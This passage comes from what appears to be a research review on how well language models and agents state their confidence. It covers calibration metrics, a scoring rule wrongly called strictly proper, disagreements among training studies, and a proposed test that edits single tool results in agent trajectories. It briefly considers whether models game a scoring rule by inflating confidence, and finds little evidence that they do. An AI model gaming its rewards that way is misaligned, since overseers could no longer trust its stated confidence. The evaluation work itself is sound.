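Most of the improvement comes from step-by-step reasoning. It lowered ECE by 0.145 and raised accuracy by 0.143, so the higher accuracy alone could account for nearly all of the better calibration. Adding the scored record lowered ECE by another 0.036 but also slightly lowered AUROC. This is plausible because the record is the same for every question in a test, so it can reveal the model's general tendency to be overconfident but contains no information about the current answer.

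A comparison of two scoring rules suggests that the models were not working out which confidence would earn the most points. Besides the logarithmic rule, Fang and colleagues tried a linear one, which adds $c - 0.25$ for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They call the linear rule strictly proper, but it is not. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is

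$$0.6(c-0.25) - 0.4(c-0.25) = 0.2(c-0.25),$$

which is highest at the maximum confidence. Models that tried to maximise their score should have become more overconfident under this rule, yet ECE differed by only 0.011 on average. They may instead have responded to the labels and the list of past mistakes. A record with invented scores would test this, but Fang and colleagues' three ablations do not include one.

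### Do the studies contradict each other?

Guo and colleagues conclude that training helps a model express the information it has about its errors, while Yang and colleagues conclude that training can detach confidence from reasoning. Part of the difference could come from the models. Guo and colleagues used text-only questions, whereas confidence in Yang and colleagues' models was linked most weakly to the description of the image.

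The training methods also differ, since VL-Calibration uses a separate measure of visual certainty as a target and the reward of Guo and colleagues does not. RLCR is the closest match between the two studies because it uses the same reward. In Yang and colleagues' replacement test, RLCR made confidence more dependent on the trace, which agrees with Guo and colleagues. But the RLCR models' confidence still rose when the whole trace was hidden, so the link between confidence and the trace remained weak.

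The studies differ most in what they measured. Guo, Wang, Fang and their colleagues compared confidence with correctness, while Yang and colleagues changed the trace. A single model could produce both sets of results if it learned to recognise questions it usually gets wrong. Its ECE, Brier score and AUROC would all improve, but its confidence would still not respond to an error in a particular trace.

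This doesn't explain why the same reward worked so well for Guo and colleagues but poorly for Wang and colleagues. Both groups theorise that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model gives responses it already gives, but their models differed before training. In Guo and colleagues' untrained model, 11.5% of wrong answers had a confidence of 0.5 or lower, which amounts to at least 8% of all answers. In Wang and colleagues' models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Guo and colleagues' model also got most of its questions wrong, so low confidence earned a better reward more often. Both differences would make low confidence easier to learn, but neither study tested this explanation.

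Applying the replacement test to Guo and colleagues' model before and after training would address the main disagreement. If inserting an error into the model's reasoning lowered its confidence more after training than before, training would have strengthened the link between confidence and reasoning as well as improved the scores.

### The equivalent test for an agent

For an agent, the natural thing to change is the result of a tool call. An evaluator would copy a recorded trajectory up to and including that result, then change only the result in the copy. The agent then states its confidence after reading each version.

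Suppose a user asks for a waterproof jacket, and the product page describes the jacket as "waterproof" in one version and "water-resistant" in the other. The evaluator can restart the agent many times from each version to estimate the true success probabilities, $q_t$ and $q'_t$, and compare

$$\Delta c = \hat{c}_t - \hat{c}'_t \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Delta q = q_t - q'_t.$$

If the success probability falls from 0.7 to 0.2 but confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, confidence moves in the right direction but by only a tenth of the correct amount. TGS-pair has no target for how much confidence should change.

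The type of change affects what the experiment can show. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes faults that show the agent an error message, such as a timeout, from corrupted results that do not. A drop in confidence after an error message might be a reaction to the word "error" rather than to its consequences. If a false result looks entirely normal, the agent has no reason to doubt it, so unchanged confidence is not a failure. The best design therefore changes the simulated shop as well as the page, so that each version of the page is true. Adding a version that rewords the page without changing its meaning would show how much confidence varies with wording alone.

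The evaluator should measure the agent's confidence immediately after the changed result. As *SSCBench* (2026) points out, later tool calls may expose a planted error early, late or never, so two agents given the same error may end up with different information. If the agent keeps its earlier confidences in memory, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, the evaluator should also repeat the test without them, since the agent might copy its last number.

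Existing fault tests provide much of the method these experiments need. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) plants a wrong argument in a tool call and compares the run with a clean run of the same task. Faults planted during live runs do not always take effect, because the agent may never call the affected tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two types of fault occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Editing a recorded trajectory avoids this problem.

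No known study changes a single tool result and records the agent's written confidence, although one may exist. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) compares confidence across kinds of tools, but not across different results from the same tool. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserts a sentence into an agent's reasoning to argue for its second-choice action, then records which action the agent prefers. The inserted sentence changed the agent's preference less often when the agent strongly favoured its first choice beforehand. The experiment did not ask the agent for a written confidence.

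The closest result comes from *The Civilization Framework* (2026), in which one agent system passes a claim to another. When the second system received a wrong claim before answering, its confidence rose by 23.6 points to 69.2, while its accuracy barely changed, from 32.5% to 34.0%. Its confidence responded to the new information but became less reliable. All the study's confidence results are exploratory under its preregistration, and an agent may respond differently to a claim from another system than to a tool result.
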